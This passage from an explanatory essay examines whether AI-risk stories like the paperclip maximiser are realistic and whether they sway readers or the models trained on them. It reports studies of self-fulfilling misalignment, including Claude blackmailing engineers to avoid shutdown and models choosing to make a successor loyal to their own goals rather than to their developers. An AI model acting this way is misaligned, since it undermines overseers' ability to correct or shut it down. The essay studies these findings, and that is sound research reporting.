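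That difference is behind a common complaint that the stories make the machine look like a genie that would have behaved perfectly if somebody had worded the wish better. A real system might ignore the wording. Someone who asks it for ten paperclips could get a million, even though the request was clear, because training had given the system a goal of making paperclips. A listener who has heard only the genie version may think that more careful wording would solve the problem.

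Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the measure developers use in training, the instruction a user gives, and the objective that best describes what the system does. The stories usually merge these. In Russell's story, all three are the same carbon dioxide score, but in a trained system they can all differ, and a better-worded ban changes only the instruction.

The complaint is justified when people use the stories to predict how AI will fail or to choose a remedy. But it isn't yet clear how often wrongly learned goals cause serious harm. Hadshar rated the evidence for them as weaker than the evidence for specification gaming. The known examples came from demonstrations, and researchers could see what a system did but not whether it had a goal. One model learned to treat photographs of tumours as malignant if they contained a ruler, which could be a wrong goal or just poor diagnosis.

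The complaint can also support a more hopeful view. If models learn their aims from training rather than from the wording of an order, they may also learn the common sense that Russell's climate system lacks. Christiano made a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky when he doubted that anyone would build a machine that maximises an explicit goal and restrain it with a makeshift ban.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is more dismissive, arguing that tales of AI developing a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about us than about language models. This may well be true of many such tales, but it doesn't affect the numbered argument, in which the machine needs no will to survive. It also can't settle what future systems will do, because a story can have psychological origins and still describe a real danger.

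### Do the stories change people's minds?

A vivid case can convince people of more than it supports, and some researchers rely on vividness to persuade. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of its blackmail experiment was to produce results visceral enough to make the risk feel real to policymakers.

In 2016, Scott Alexander tested whether essays about AI risk persuade their readers, and described the experiment in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He assigned readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, including a draft of his own *Superintelligence FAQ*. The fifth, a placebo by the physicist Sean Carroll, argued that we may not be living in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names from the essays. Seventy per cent of readers said they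 had finished their essay.

The main question was how concerned people were about AI risk overall, on a scale from 1 to 10. Everyone answered it after reading, but only half also answered it before, because Alexander worried that people who remembered their first answer would raise it to please him. Those who had answered beforehand responded the same way as the others.

Average concern rose by 0.5 points. The difference between the AI essays and the placebo was statistically significant, but the differences among the four AI essays were not. After a month, about two-thirds of the effect remained. The table gives average answers to more specific questions.

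| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within a year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The readers were hardly typical of the public. They followed Alexander's blog, and 60 per cent already knew the subject at least fairly well. Those with only a little knowledge became 0.8 points more concerned, but that figure is less certain because the group was smaller. According to a reader's count in the comments, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the second. More than a third therefore dropped out, and those who stayed may have cared more.

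Another reader pointed out that people could easily tell whether their essay was about AI risk, and might have raised their answers out of politeness to a writer they liked. Alexander replied that some people given the placebo essay had asked what it had to do with AI, which suggests that not everyone noticed.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the stories from that of the arguments around them, because the essays contained both. One person's reaction shows that a story can put a reader off. In Lyle Cantor's essay, Cantor told a parable about a machine that makes paperclips, then assumed the reader would object that an intelligent machine would realise this was pointless. This reader, who had grown up on science fiction and had never believed that, felt patronised and stopped reading.

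Half a point on a ten-point scale is a small change, and we can't tell from it whether readers drew the right conclusion. Someone who becomes more worried after reading about the cancer AI may have learned that a ban on killing isn't enough, or may have found the missiles frightening.

### Do the stories change AI models?

Language models learn from collections of text that include these stories. If much of that text portrays AI as dangerous, a model might learn to behave dangerously when it plays the part of an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

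Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on web text from which they had removed most material about AI, including science fiction about characters such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI behaves badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

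The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, in per cent. The invented documents covered only some of the scenarios.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
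|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Removing text about AI helped, which suggests that the ordinary web pushes models towards bad choices. Adding more bad examples made little difference, and none in scenarios the documents didn't cover. Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. On this evidence, writers needn't stop telling Russell's story, because developers can add better stories.

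The good examples still helped after the models were trained further to be helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

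However, choosing between two written options is very different from acting. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports an attempt to repeat the result on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 of the good documents, one on the same number of bad ones and one on neither, then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code.

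The models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and models trained on either kind did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on texts about any kind of misbehaviour may make a model more alert to it. They used only one kind of document and added it late in training, so earlier or more varied texts might work better.

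Anthropic gives the stories a larger role. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits the experiments in which models facing fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, Vermes (2026) reports that the company believes the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic added that its later training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Vermes objects that avoiding such behaviour is the company's job, and that it was shifting the blame to everyone who had ever written about AI.

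The two points are compatible, because a company can be right about where a fault came from and still be responsible for fixing it. But Anthropic's evidence for the cause is indirect. Fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced the bad behaviour, as one would expect if fiction had caused it, but so did chats about users' ethical dilemmas. The results of OpenAI's blackmail test fit Anthropic's account only in part. The model trained on good documents behaved best, but the model trained on bad ones still behaved better than the model trained on neither.

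The bad documents in these experiments describe AIs that deceive people, seek power or avoid shutdown, whereas the climate system in Russell's thought experiment does what its instructions require. Nobody has shown that exposing a model to text about a machine that follows instructions literally makes the model follow instructions more literally.

The research makes it harder to use tests on language models as evidence that the stories are realistic. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that in unfamiliar situations Claude treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and falls back on what it has read about AI. A model that blackmails an engineer in an invented office may therefore be continuing a familiar plot rather than working out for itself that blackmail serves its goal. It could do the same in a real office, so the danger would be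 no less real. But because the model would have got the idea from the stories, its behaviour couldn't count as independent evidence that they were right.
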